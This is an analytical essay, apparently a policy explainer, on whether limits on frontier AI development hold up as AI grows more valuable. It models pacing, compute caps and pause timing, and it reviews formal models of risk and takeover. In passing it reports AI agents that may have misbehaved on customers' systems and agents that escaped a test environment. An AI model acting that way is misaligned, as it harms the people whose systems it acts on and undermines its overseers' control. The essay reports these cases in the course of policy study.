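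It is only weak evidence, though, because asking for a limit is much easier than living under one. Nothing governments and companies agreed to in these months legally requires a developer to slow down, and Amodei's proposal is not law. The limit he wants is also designed to give up little. In September, he said that coordinated pacing could allow more time for safety research without sacrificing companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. The growing rewards of AI may not have ended calls for a limit, but they may have influenced the kind of limit AI executives are willing to ask for.

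Amodei still rejects a pause, and in his November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. Only the second of these reasons is plainly an argument from forgone benefits. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is closer to the first, since it reflects his wish to stay ahead of other countries. The weakness of the commitments is therefore not clear evidence that forgone benefits are what hold governments back.

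### Will the calls survive commercial pressure?

Axios and Martin both call the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In an invented example, two companies each gain $10 billion by racing, but each company that races also causes an expected loss of $6 billion to itself and another $6 billion to the other company.

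| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| A company that slows down | 0 | −$6 billion |
| A company that races | +$4 billion | −$2 billion |

A company is $4 billion better off racing than slowing down, whatever its rival does. But each company loses $2 billion if both race and nothing if both slow down.

Now suppose AI becomes twice as valuable and twice as dangerous. Every figure in the table doubles, and each company still has the same reason to race. But the companies also gain twice as much from an agreement to slow down together, so they have more reason to ask for one. This fits the events of 2026 fairly well, when executives who agreed about the danger within a day still wanted assurance that their rivals would slow down too. A company would slow down alone only if the danger to itself outgrew the prize, which in this example means an expected loss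 of more than $10 billion from its own racing. A government with effective penalties could make both companies slow down well before that.

But governments have their own reasons to hesitate. Martin cited a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, and argued that any decision that hurt these companies commercially would probably affect the whole economy. AI shares fell in the days after the chief executives called for a slowdown. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on the promise of AI, and a third of American wealth is in those shares. If a limit cut their price by 40%, as in the earlier valuation example, the country would lose about 13% of its wealth on paper. That is an extreme case, since shares in every company that investors associate with AI would have to fall that steeply, but it shows why politicians might welcome a petition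 and still avoid passing a law.

Martin also found fatalism in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible. People who believe this see an indefinite pause as impractical and hope only to slow development enough for safety measures to catch up. Their support for pacing may be firm without making them more likely to support a halt.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and doubts they will hold when they become inconvenient. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. In September, Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic was then leading the AI race and had been profitable for two quarters in a row.

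Amodei compares the embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators paid by the AI industry's own investors are not very independent, and if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, many will eventually apply to become employees. Karpf thinks the arrangement resembles Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it audited, more than it resembles modern bank supervision. A legal requirement, which Amodei has asked for since September, would deal with part of this problem, because without one a company can withdraw the evaluators' access when their findings start to cost it money.

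Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example of safety, and so encourages other companies to race as well. He says it has sometimes, but not always, done the right thing against its own near-term interests.

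## The case that a well-designed limit gives up only part of AI's value

Amodei's speed limit would let customers keep every model they have now, and stronger models would still arrive, but later. "Progress will still seem fast," Amodei wrote in September. People who hold the third view have limits like this in mind. The forgone benefit is only the difference between what AI would provide with the limit and without it, and they think the drafters have a lot of control over the size of that difference.

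### Growth under a complete halt

Even a complete halt might leave room for a lot of economic growth. A reader commenting on Matthew Barnett's 2026 essay expected growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI intelligence stayed at its 2027 level, because existing AI could be adapted to new uses such as robotics. The reader thought current models were already intelligent enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and that the remaining work was ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. They predicted that robots would replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027.

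Barnett was very sceptical. He pointed out that most pause proposals would restrict the supply of chips, which robot makers also need. Robotics would suffer less than language models, because a lack of data holds it back more than a lack of computing power. But one of the main ways to get that data is simulation, which also takes a lot of computing power. He did not expect robots to replace 10% of current manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause.

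That last answer weakens his case in the short run, because if robots will be slow to arrive either way, a pause gives up little in robotics before 2030. His point about chips is better, because it shows that the loss depends on what the limit covers. A rule about training large language models would have little effect on robot makers, but a ceiling on the chip supply would affect them substantially.

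Even if the reader is right about 5% growth, the forgone benefit could be enormous. Suppose the economy would otherwise have grown by 30% a year, as Barnett's simple growth models suggest. After five years of 5% growth, it would be 66% smaller than it would have been without the limit. If it would otherwise have grown by 10% a year, it would be 21% smaller. But in both cases people's incomes would rise faster than they do now, and they might not feel deprived.

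### Lag, slowdown and freeze

Suppose that the value of the strongest available models is 100 today and would grow by 60% a year without a limit. Under a six-month lag, everyone gets each improvement half a year later than they would have. A slowdown cuts annual growth to 30%, and a freeze holds the value at 100. After t years, the share of AI's value that each limit gives up is

lag: 1 − 1/1.6^0.5

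slowdown: 1 − (1.3/1.6)^t

freeze: 1 − 1/1.6^t

| Year | Value without a limit | Given up under the lag | Given up under the slowdown | Given up under the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 34 (21%) | 30 (19%) | 60 (38%) |
| 2 | 256 | 54 (21%) | 87 (34%) | 156 (61%) |
| 3 | 410 | 86 (21%) | 190 (46%) | 310 (76%) |
| 5 | 1,049 | 220 (21%) | 677 (65%) | 949 (90%) |

In the first year, the slowdown gives up a slightly smaller share of AI's value than the lag does. By the fifth year, the slowdown gives up three times as much as the lag, and the freeze more than four times as much. Only the lag gives up a constant share, because t does not appear in its formula.

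Forgone benefits still rise under all three. Under the lag they grow by 60% a year, as fast as AI's value. The lag therefore lowers the starting value of the ratio R but doesn't slow the growth of forgone benefits. If voters will accept a sacrifice of at most 220, they abandon the freeze after about two and a half years and the lag after five. The lag does better if perceived harm averted also grows by 60% a year, because R then stays constant.

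The 21% also depends on steady growth. If AI's value began to quadruple every year, the same six-month lag would give up half of it. People who expect AI to speed up its own development should therefore expect even a fixed lag to give up a larger share of that value.

Drafters can turn a freeze into a slowdown by letting a ceiling rise on a schedule. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends such ceilings, or adjustable taxes, over an absolute pause. Nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful, so a pause may come too early. Officials can tighten an adjustable ceiling when they know more.

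They could also restrict the growth of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving that growth rate also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The model assumes there will be no explosion driven by software alone, and doubling the time horizon may not double AI's value.

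### When adoption is slow

In the table, a better model becomes valuable the moment it appears, but companies have to reorganise their work around it and some customers are slow to trust it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of progress in capabilities will. The delay may be very long in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that the use of AI in these fields lags decades behind its invention.

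If the economy always gets its value from the models available two years earlier, every row of the table moves down two years. None of the three limits gives up anything until the third year. In year five, the freeze gives up 76% instead of 90%, and the slowdown gives up 46% instead of 65%. The lag still gives up 21%, but of a much smaller total.

A freeze would give up even less value if organisations were the only thing holding AI back. Suppose companies could already get three times as much value from existing models as they do, but can raise the value they get by at most 30% a year. They would need a little over four years to catch up with today's models, and would lose nothing from a freeze until then.

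That is an extreme case, and Kapoor and colleagues don't go that far. They take AI's potential to transform society seriously, but they disagree with the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. If the executives are right, a freeze gives up faster adoption as well as better models.

Slower progress could also encourage companies to adopt AI sooner. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can install AI now, run a limited pilot or wait. The company can't recover the cost of installation, and a system installed now may benefit from only part of the improvement in later models.

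Suppose installation costs $1.2 million, today's models would earn the company $1 million a year, and a system installed now captures a quarter of next year's improvement. If next year's models could earn $3 million, installing now nets $1.3 million over the two years and waiting nets $1.8 million, so the company waits. If they could earn only $1.6 million, installing now nets $0.95 million and waiting nets $0.4 million, so the company goes ahead. Barnett's critic thought robot makers were in a similar position and had good reason to hold off mass production for a year or two while AI improves so quickly.

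But the company that installs early ends up with $0.95 million rather than $1.8 million. In Tewari's model, better future models never reduce the value of any choice, so slower progress can bring adoption forward but can't make the company richer. Earlier adoption makes up only part of the difference between the two paths.

### How long the proposed waits would delay AI

The day after Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published estimates of how long the wait would delay two milestones. At the first, AI can do all AI research as well as the best humans. At the second, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates a delay of about two months for the first and about three and a half to five months for the second. This assumes that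 the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

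Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. But the delays are longer than the waits themselves, and they are longer for later milestones, so a waiting period is somewhere between a lag and a slowdown.

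Most of the economic loss comes from delaying the second milestone, since a company that automates its own research doesn't immediately benefit the public. If AI's value grows 60% a year, a delay of three and a half to five months gives up 13–18% of that value while the delay lasts, and a four-week delay gives up about 4%. AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would probably grow in value much faster, making these shares larger.

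All of these delays are medians, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being longer, and Lifland says the distributions around them are wide. The milestones are even harder to date. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a model derived from the AI Futures one and changed its assumption about how quickly AI learns to judge whether a promising experimental result has real value. That change moved the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

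Changing one contestable assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, at least four times as much as the waiting period does. If the milestone arrived late, nobody could tell whether the limit had caused the delay. That should make forgone benefits less of a political problem, but supporters of the limit would find it just as hard to show that it had achieved anything.

### Giving the chips to customers

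A compute cap can benefit customers at first. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited figures for how they use their chips and then move some chips out of research on stronger models. In its example, the share used for that research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, giving customers 2.7 times as much computing power on the day the rule takes effect.

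Suppose the service's value rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, so customers start out 64% better off. If the cap then cuts growth from 60% to 30% a year, they stay better off than they would have been without it for almost two and a half years. During that time the forgone benefit is negative, at least for customers.

Customers have to want the extra capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic says that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. But chips a company bought for training may not suit customers, and Anthropic warns in the same filing that it could be left with infrastructure that doesn't fit its needs.

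How much the cap slows progress depends on what drives that progress. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to help from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in research computing, and concludes that this favours restricting research computing.

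Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, cutting research computing from 64% to 19% of the total would slow progress to about 58% of its former speed if labour stayed the same. Progress would slow further where AI does the research, because AI researchers run on the same chips.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), colleagues at the AI Futures Project, consider caps about as good as rules that keep new models out of AI research, or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows research at once and the rules on new models have longer-lasting effects. Caps may be hard to enforce, however. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks limits on computing power and other inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies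 could game them fairly easily.

### Slower now, more later

Some advocates go further and argue that a slower pace could produce more value in the end. Rao (2026) subtitles the essay *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives some evidence for this. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. Parrack thinks that pacing that leaves companies free to deploy AI may slow the United States little or not at all overall.

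Suppose a company that sprints loses two months of every year to failures of this kind. A company that avoided them all would make the same progress at 83% of the sprinter's speed. But slowing down prevents failures only if the company uses the time to make its systems safer, and even then some will happen. OpenAI's troubles show that sprinting can waste time, but not how much of that waste a limit would prevent.

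Leicht makes a political version of the argument. For people who want AI to advance, the worst outcome is a crackdown in which the government nearly nationalises the industry. That is most likely if progress frightens officials who have no milder measure ready, so a modest limit now might protect the benefits of AI later. Like those who think visible danger sustains a limit, Leicht expects alarm to move governments, but sees that alarm as a threat to growth.

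Amodei described the trade-off in terms of insurance in August 2025, more than a year before he called for pacing. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the interviewer John Collison asked whether the big risk of AI was that regulation would slow it down and people would miss out on the benefits. Amodei replied that the real choice might be between 10% economic growth and 9% growth with insurance against the dangers. His figures were illustrative, and he didn't name any measures that would reduce growth by one percentage point.

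The loss from giving up a percentage point of annual growth accumulates, because the economy grows more slowly every year instead of falling behind once. The economy would be 0.9% smaller than otherwise after one year, 8.7% smaller after ten and 17% smaller after twenty. If we count only output in the tenth year, the limit is worthwhile if it prevents a disaster that would otherwise have had more than an 8.7% chance of destroying the whole economy by then. The threshold is lower for anyone who thinks people's deaths are worse than the loss of what they produce.

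A forum user who shared the interview quoted a 2014 argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that growth can't continue forever, so people in the distant future will live after progress has run its course, whether that happened early or late. From their perspective, a delay hardly matters compared with a catastrophe. The forum user doubted that many people care as much about outcomes thousands of years away as about the next few decades. Voters who have to renew a limit every few years almost certainly don't give the distant future that much weight.

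### Whether cheap limits buy much safety

A limit that gives up very little may also achieve very little. To improve the ratio, a design has to lower B, the forgone benefit, proportionally more than it lowers H, the harm averted. A limit that gives up 4% of AI's value but averts only 1% of the danger has a worse ratio than a freeze that gives up 90% and averts 90%. The weaker limit might still survive longer, because few people would bother to fight it.

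In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day wait on these grounds. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver who knows he is near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog and proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85. In his view, the driver needs to stop the car. He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, which he calls optimistic. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, and Gould and Bostock estimate a delay less than half that long.

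The forecasters who favour stronger limits agree that small delays won't be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of recursive self-improvement, by about a year. They think this is most likely too little, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. If they are right, a limit that does enough for safety will be closer to the slowdown or the freeze in the table than to the lag.

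A rule that stops development only when a model fails a safety review also seems to give up little of AI's value, since it forgoes nothing while models pass. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that such a rule may stop development too late. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the reviews will rest on contested judgements, and Westover expects commercial pressure to get models approved. The prospect of losing AI's benefits could therefore weaken a limit even if nobody repeals it.

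Gan's model gives stronger support for limits that sacrifice little of AI's value. It covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. A company uses 50% of its computing power for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator moves chips from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, because early safety knowledge reduces the risk at every later stage. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received, or about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts out smaller.

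Those probabilities come from a scenario based on judgements about risk, so we can't use them to estimate how much safety a real regulator would get for the money. The measure also doesn't delay any new AI capability. In the model, slowing research hurts customers in two ways: they wait longer for better AI models and for the chips that become available when the research is finished.

When a company uses most of its chips for research, slowing research gives up less value than cutting customer services for the same added safety. One leading developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, which is a large enough share for this to hold. Slowing research also becomes the better option when the regulator is willing to cut customer services further, because each additional cut to a shrinking service hurts customers more.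 Once they are giving up about a third of their services, slowing research is the less harmful way to add safety, even if customers could use every chip that the research would eventually free up.

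## What formal models say about waiting as the prize grows

Philosophers and economists who build formal models of AI timing usually ask how long a society should wait, assuming that one well-informed planner decides for everybody. How long a society will actually wait depends on voters and officials who have not done the calculation and may not share the planner's aims. The models can still help test an assumption behind much of the dispute, that the case for waiting gets weaker as AI becomes more valuable.

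As the potential benefits of frontier AI grow, people lose more by delaying it, but they also lose more if a catastrophe destroys those benefits. It takes some arithmetic to see which effect is stronger.

### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might cure diseases and stop ageing, or it might kill everyone at once.

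He takes average remaining life without superintelligence to be 40 years. If ageing stopped and everyone faced the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching now then gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

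In this version, a growing prize does favour going ahead. If superintelligence extended remaining life to only 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. But the alternative is never to build it, which hardly anyone proposes. Bostrom thinks that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

His second model lets the planner choose a date. Safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today and r the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). A launch after t years gives people an expected

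E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

years of life. The first term is the life they get before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is down to about 19%. Slower research does not always mean a longer wait. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the planner launches immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. If it falls by 90% a year, the planner waits 1.7 years, by which time most of the risk is gone.

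### A future a thousand times better

If each year of life after a successful launch were a thousand times better than a year of life today, the best wait would fall by about three months, from 9.4 years to 9.1.

The prize has so little effect because it appears on both sides of the decision. During another year of waiting, people have a 2.5% chance of dying and missing the prize. Research during that year also lowers the chance that a failed launch takes the prize from them. Once life afterwards is so good that the years before it hardly matter, its value cancels out, and waiting stops being worthwhile when

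r × p = m0 × (1 − p)

where p is the current risk of catastrophe. In this example p is then 19%, however wonderful the future may be.

The best length of wait is somewhat different for people who care less about the distant future. The table gives it for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, first with all years counting equally and then with each year counting 3% less than the one before.

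| Quality of life after success, compared with today | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 9.1 years | 3.6 years |

With discounting, most of the extra 1,360 years are too far off to matter much, so improving the quality of life adds a lot of value at first. Doubling it shortens the wait by more than four and a half years, while going from ten times as good to a thousand times as good shortens the wait by only another six months. A person who discounts the future this way can reasonably argue for ending the limit sooner as AI's promise grows from modest to large. That argument eventually stops working, because the risk they should accept at launch rises from 15% to 34% and no further, even for an infinite prize.

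Better medicine in the meantime would make waiting less risky. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. They would then be less likely to die during a 50-year wait than they are now during a ten-year wait. So if a limit leaves existing AI models in use and those models help develop better treatments, people could wait for AI's other benefits at less risk.

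Bostrom also lets the pace of safety research vary. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones, which was Amodei's complaint about the models of 2023. Once they can study the system itself, they learn very quickly for some weeks or months, but after a year or so the easy problems run out. In most of these scenarios the best plan is to pause for months or a few years between building the system and deploying it, and in some it is also worth hurrying to build it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

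### Objections to the surgery model

The most serious objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. He restricts the paper to existing people, leaving the wider view for later work, and doesn't try to rebut the objection. In 2003 he argued that if future people count, even a very long delay can in theory be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction. The 97% figure follows from one moral standpoint, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

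A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for safer AI, but a dying person cannot wait a year. Bostrom argues that most theories that give priority to the worse off would shorten the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left. An exception is the view that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. On that view, the young have much more to lose than the old, so the wait should be considerably longer. Bostrom thinks extra years seem worth little mainly because old people are so often ill, and he points out that patients disagree that such years are worth little. In one study, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

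He also notes that differences between people could keep a limit in place too long. If the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait. By the time their interests change, a younger group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. The limit could then continue past the best date to end it, even though the prize had grown all along.

The third objection is that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom agrees, and adds diminishing returns to extra years, using a curvature of 0.26 from research on how people value length of life. This lowers the threshold in the go/no-go comparison from 97% to about 93%. In the timing model, it lengthens the waits without changing the general pattern. But 0.26 is mild, and economists usually find that extra consumption loses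 value much faster.

### Richer people should accept less risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones models consumption instead of lifespan. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run the AI. When the planner switches it off, people keep the wealth they have gained and the danger ends.

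With T for the number of years, g for the growth rate and δ for the yearly risk, the planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the value of being alive at consumption c, which has been growing at the rate g. One more year of AI adds about g × c × u′(c) to that value and puts δ × u(c) at risk. The planner stops when the two are equal, or when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which Jones takes to be about 6 in the United States today. The right side is 10, so the planner runs AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

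People reach that point because each extra dollar of consumption benefits them less as they get richer, but they would still lose everything if they died. They are therefore willing to give up more consumption for the same amount of safety. In 2007, Robert Hall and Jones used this mechanism to explain why societies spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer.

How soon the planner stops depends on how fast the returns diminish, which economists describe with a curvature coefficient. At a coefficient of 1 (log utility), doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. At 2 it cuts that value to a quarter, and at 3 to an eighth. The table applies the stopping rule to Jones's 10% growth rate and then to a prize that grows twice as fast.

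| Curvature | 10% growth: AI runs for | Total risk taken | 20% growth: AI runs for | Total risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 33% | 70 years | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 5.5 years | 5.3% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% | 2.9 years | 2.8% |

With log utility and 10% growth, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner stops AI when people are 57% richer. Doubling growth to 20% then adds only a year and about one percentage point of risk. At 30% growth, the planner stops after 5.0 years, slightly sooner than at 20%, because people become rich enough to want safety sooner.

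This model keeps the danger at 1% a year, but people who expect alarm to sustain a limit on AI think its dangers grow with its benefits. If doubling the growth rate also doubles the yearly risk, g/δ is still 10. Faster progress then leads the planner to stop in half the time, at the same level of wealth and after taking the same total risk.

Jones's result favours a limit only when the benefit is more consumption. When he lets AI also reduce death rates, the risk people should accept rises greatly, as Bostrom notes, because they are now risking lives to save lives. A limit should therefore be harder to maintain if people believe AI will cure cancer than if they expect it to raise incomes.

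### Why one threshold is 97% and another 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare two futures for humanity as a whole. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions, which the two economists think explosive growth would require. If its goals are compatible with human flourishing, consumption grows by 30% a year, and if they aren't, everyone dies immediately. The planner should accept the gamble only if the probability of extinction is below

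p = 1 − W0 / WA

where W0 is total discounted welfare without the takeover and WA is total discounted welfare if the takeover goes well. With 3% discounting and a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the threshold is 0.28%. (One sentence of the paper gives it as 0.0028%, but the paper's own table and formulas give 0.28%.)

Here is how the threshold moves as the prize grows:

| Yearly growth after a successful takeover | Acceptable risk with log utility | Acceptable risk with a curvature of 1.5 |
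|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 0.18% |
| 20% | 34.9% | 0.25% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.28% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 0.30% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 0.36% |

When the curvature is above 1, welfare has a maximum, no matter how much people consume. In the baseline, people today already enjoy about 99.5% of it. AI can add at most the remaining 0.5%, which isn't worth even a 1% chance of death.

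The exact figure is less trustworthy than the pattern. The published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. That ratio seems far too high, since it would mean that somebody living on a few dollars a year had a life worth living. If the ratio were 50, the same formula would give a threshold of 8.8%, and unlimited growth would raise it only to about 11%, so a larger prize would still eventually have little further effect on the threshold.

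Discounting explains part of the gap between the two papers. A 3% discount rate lowers the threshold in Bostrom's go/no-go comparison from 97% to 44%. Most of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions about what happens if people refuse the gamble. Bostrom compares people to dying patients whom only surgery can save. Growiec and Prettner assume that humanity survives indefinitely without AI and gets steadily richer, and they don't count the deaths of individuals. In their model, AI offers humanity more consumption when it already has nearly everything that consumption can provide.

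Bostrom's figure is the better starting point for someone who thinks superintelligence would stop ageing and who cares mainly about people now alive. The other figure suits someone who cares about the survival of humanity and expects AI mostly to make people richer. Neither figure is an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

Growiec and Prettner also doubt that a planner like theirs will make the decision. They expect it to fall to a few political leaders and chief executives, whose careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks. For them, the log-utility column may be the better guide, and in that column a growing prize matters a great deal. The models could therefore correctly describe what a cautious public should want without predicting what its leaders will do.

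### When a pause should start

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a companion to the paper on safety research and customers' chips, examines the timing of a pause. It uses the same 18-month scenario, in the version with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The danger comes from two sources. Operating a model of a given strength adds risk every month, and each step up to a stronger model adds risk that depends on the size of the step.

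Gan adds these dangers up into a cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.386 means a 75% probability.

The most surprising result is that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70% even if safety research achieves nothing during it. The company holds a fairly weak model for an extra year, which adds 0.028 to H, but its computing power quadruples in that time. Development is therefore faster when it resumes, and it finishes only about five months later than it would have without the pause. As a result, the company spends less time operating the most dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201 from H.

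A later pause holds the company at a more dangerous model, while the reduction in risk afterwards stays about the same. The two effects balance when the pause starts near month 13. Starting later makes catastrophe more likely, and a pause that starts in month 15 raises the probability by almost 8 percentage points.

This depends heavily on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous whether the company takes a year or a week. If hurrying makes the step more dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the gain, as people who worry about a compute overhang expect. The whole 0.201 comes from going faster later, so it is unwise to rely on an early pause that produces no useful research.

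Slowing down without stopping does worse in the same circumstances. A rule that cuts research on stronger models to about 8% of computing power makes the company finish a year late. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

Useful research makes a pause much more valuable. Let A be the hazard still ahead, w the monthly hazard of holding the current model, and m the rate at which a month of research reduces all later hazard. A month of pause then saves roughly

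m × A − w

At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. If the company moves its research chips into safety work for the whole 12 months and then develops AI at the original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Near the end, a pause no longer helps because the current model is so dangerous and so little development remains.

Gan therefore mostly favours an early pause, where Bostrom favours a late one. In Gan's model, the best start moves to around month 9 only if stronger models make research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early also stops applying to later models. The underlying disagreement is over whether a powerful system is dangerous before anyone launches it. Bostrom assumes that a finished system does no harm until then, although he accepts that the world around it might become more dangerous. In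 Gan's model, merely operating the system is a risk. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July are a reason to take that risk seriously.

Gan's risk calculation leaves out AI's benefits, so the best starting date would be the same if AI were worth ten times as much. The paper separately reports the share of services that customers lose, which depends on the period measured. Under one plan, all chips do safety research for the first seven and a half months, and customers get nothing. This plan keeps the monthly danger below a ceiling and delays development by less than a year. Customers lose about half of the value they would have received over the first two years, but only about 4% over five years.

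A planner would look at the 4%, but a politician facing an election within two years would have to defend the half. The plan also works only if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no rule can meet both the ceiling and a one-year deadline. Nobody has yet measured how productive safety research is.

### What would justify loosening a limit

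In these models, a planner has good reason to stop waiting if the risk has fallen so far that another year of research would save fewer people than die of ordinary causes in that year, or if research has stopped making progress. Learning that AI is worth another trillion dollars a year is a much weaker reason, because a government that doubles its estimate of AI's future value should also double its estimate of how much of that value a catastrophe would destroy. If this loss counts as part of the harm, the numerator and denominator of R rise together.

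A larger prize justifies taking more risk in three narrow cases: if the value people get from extra consumption never falls much as they get richer, if they discount the future and the prize is still modest, or if AI would save lives that nothing else could save. The last case is the strongest, but even then the acceptable risk at launch stops rising once the prize is large, as long as safety research keeps making progress.

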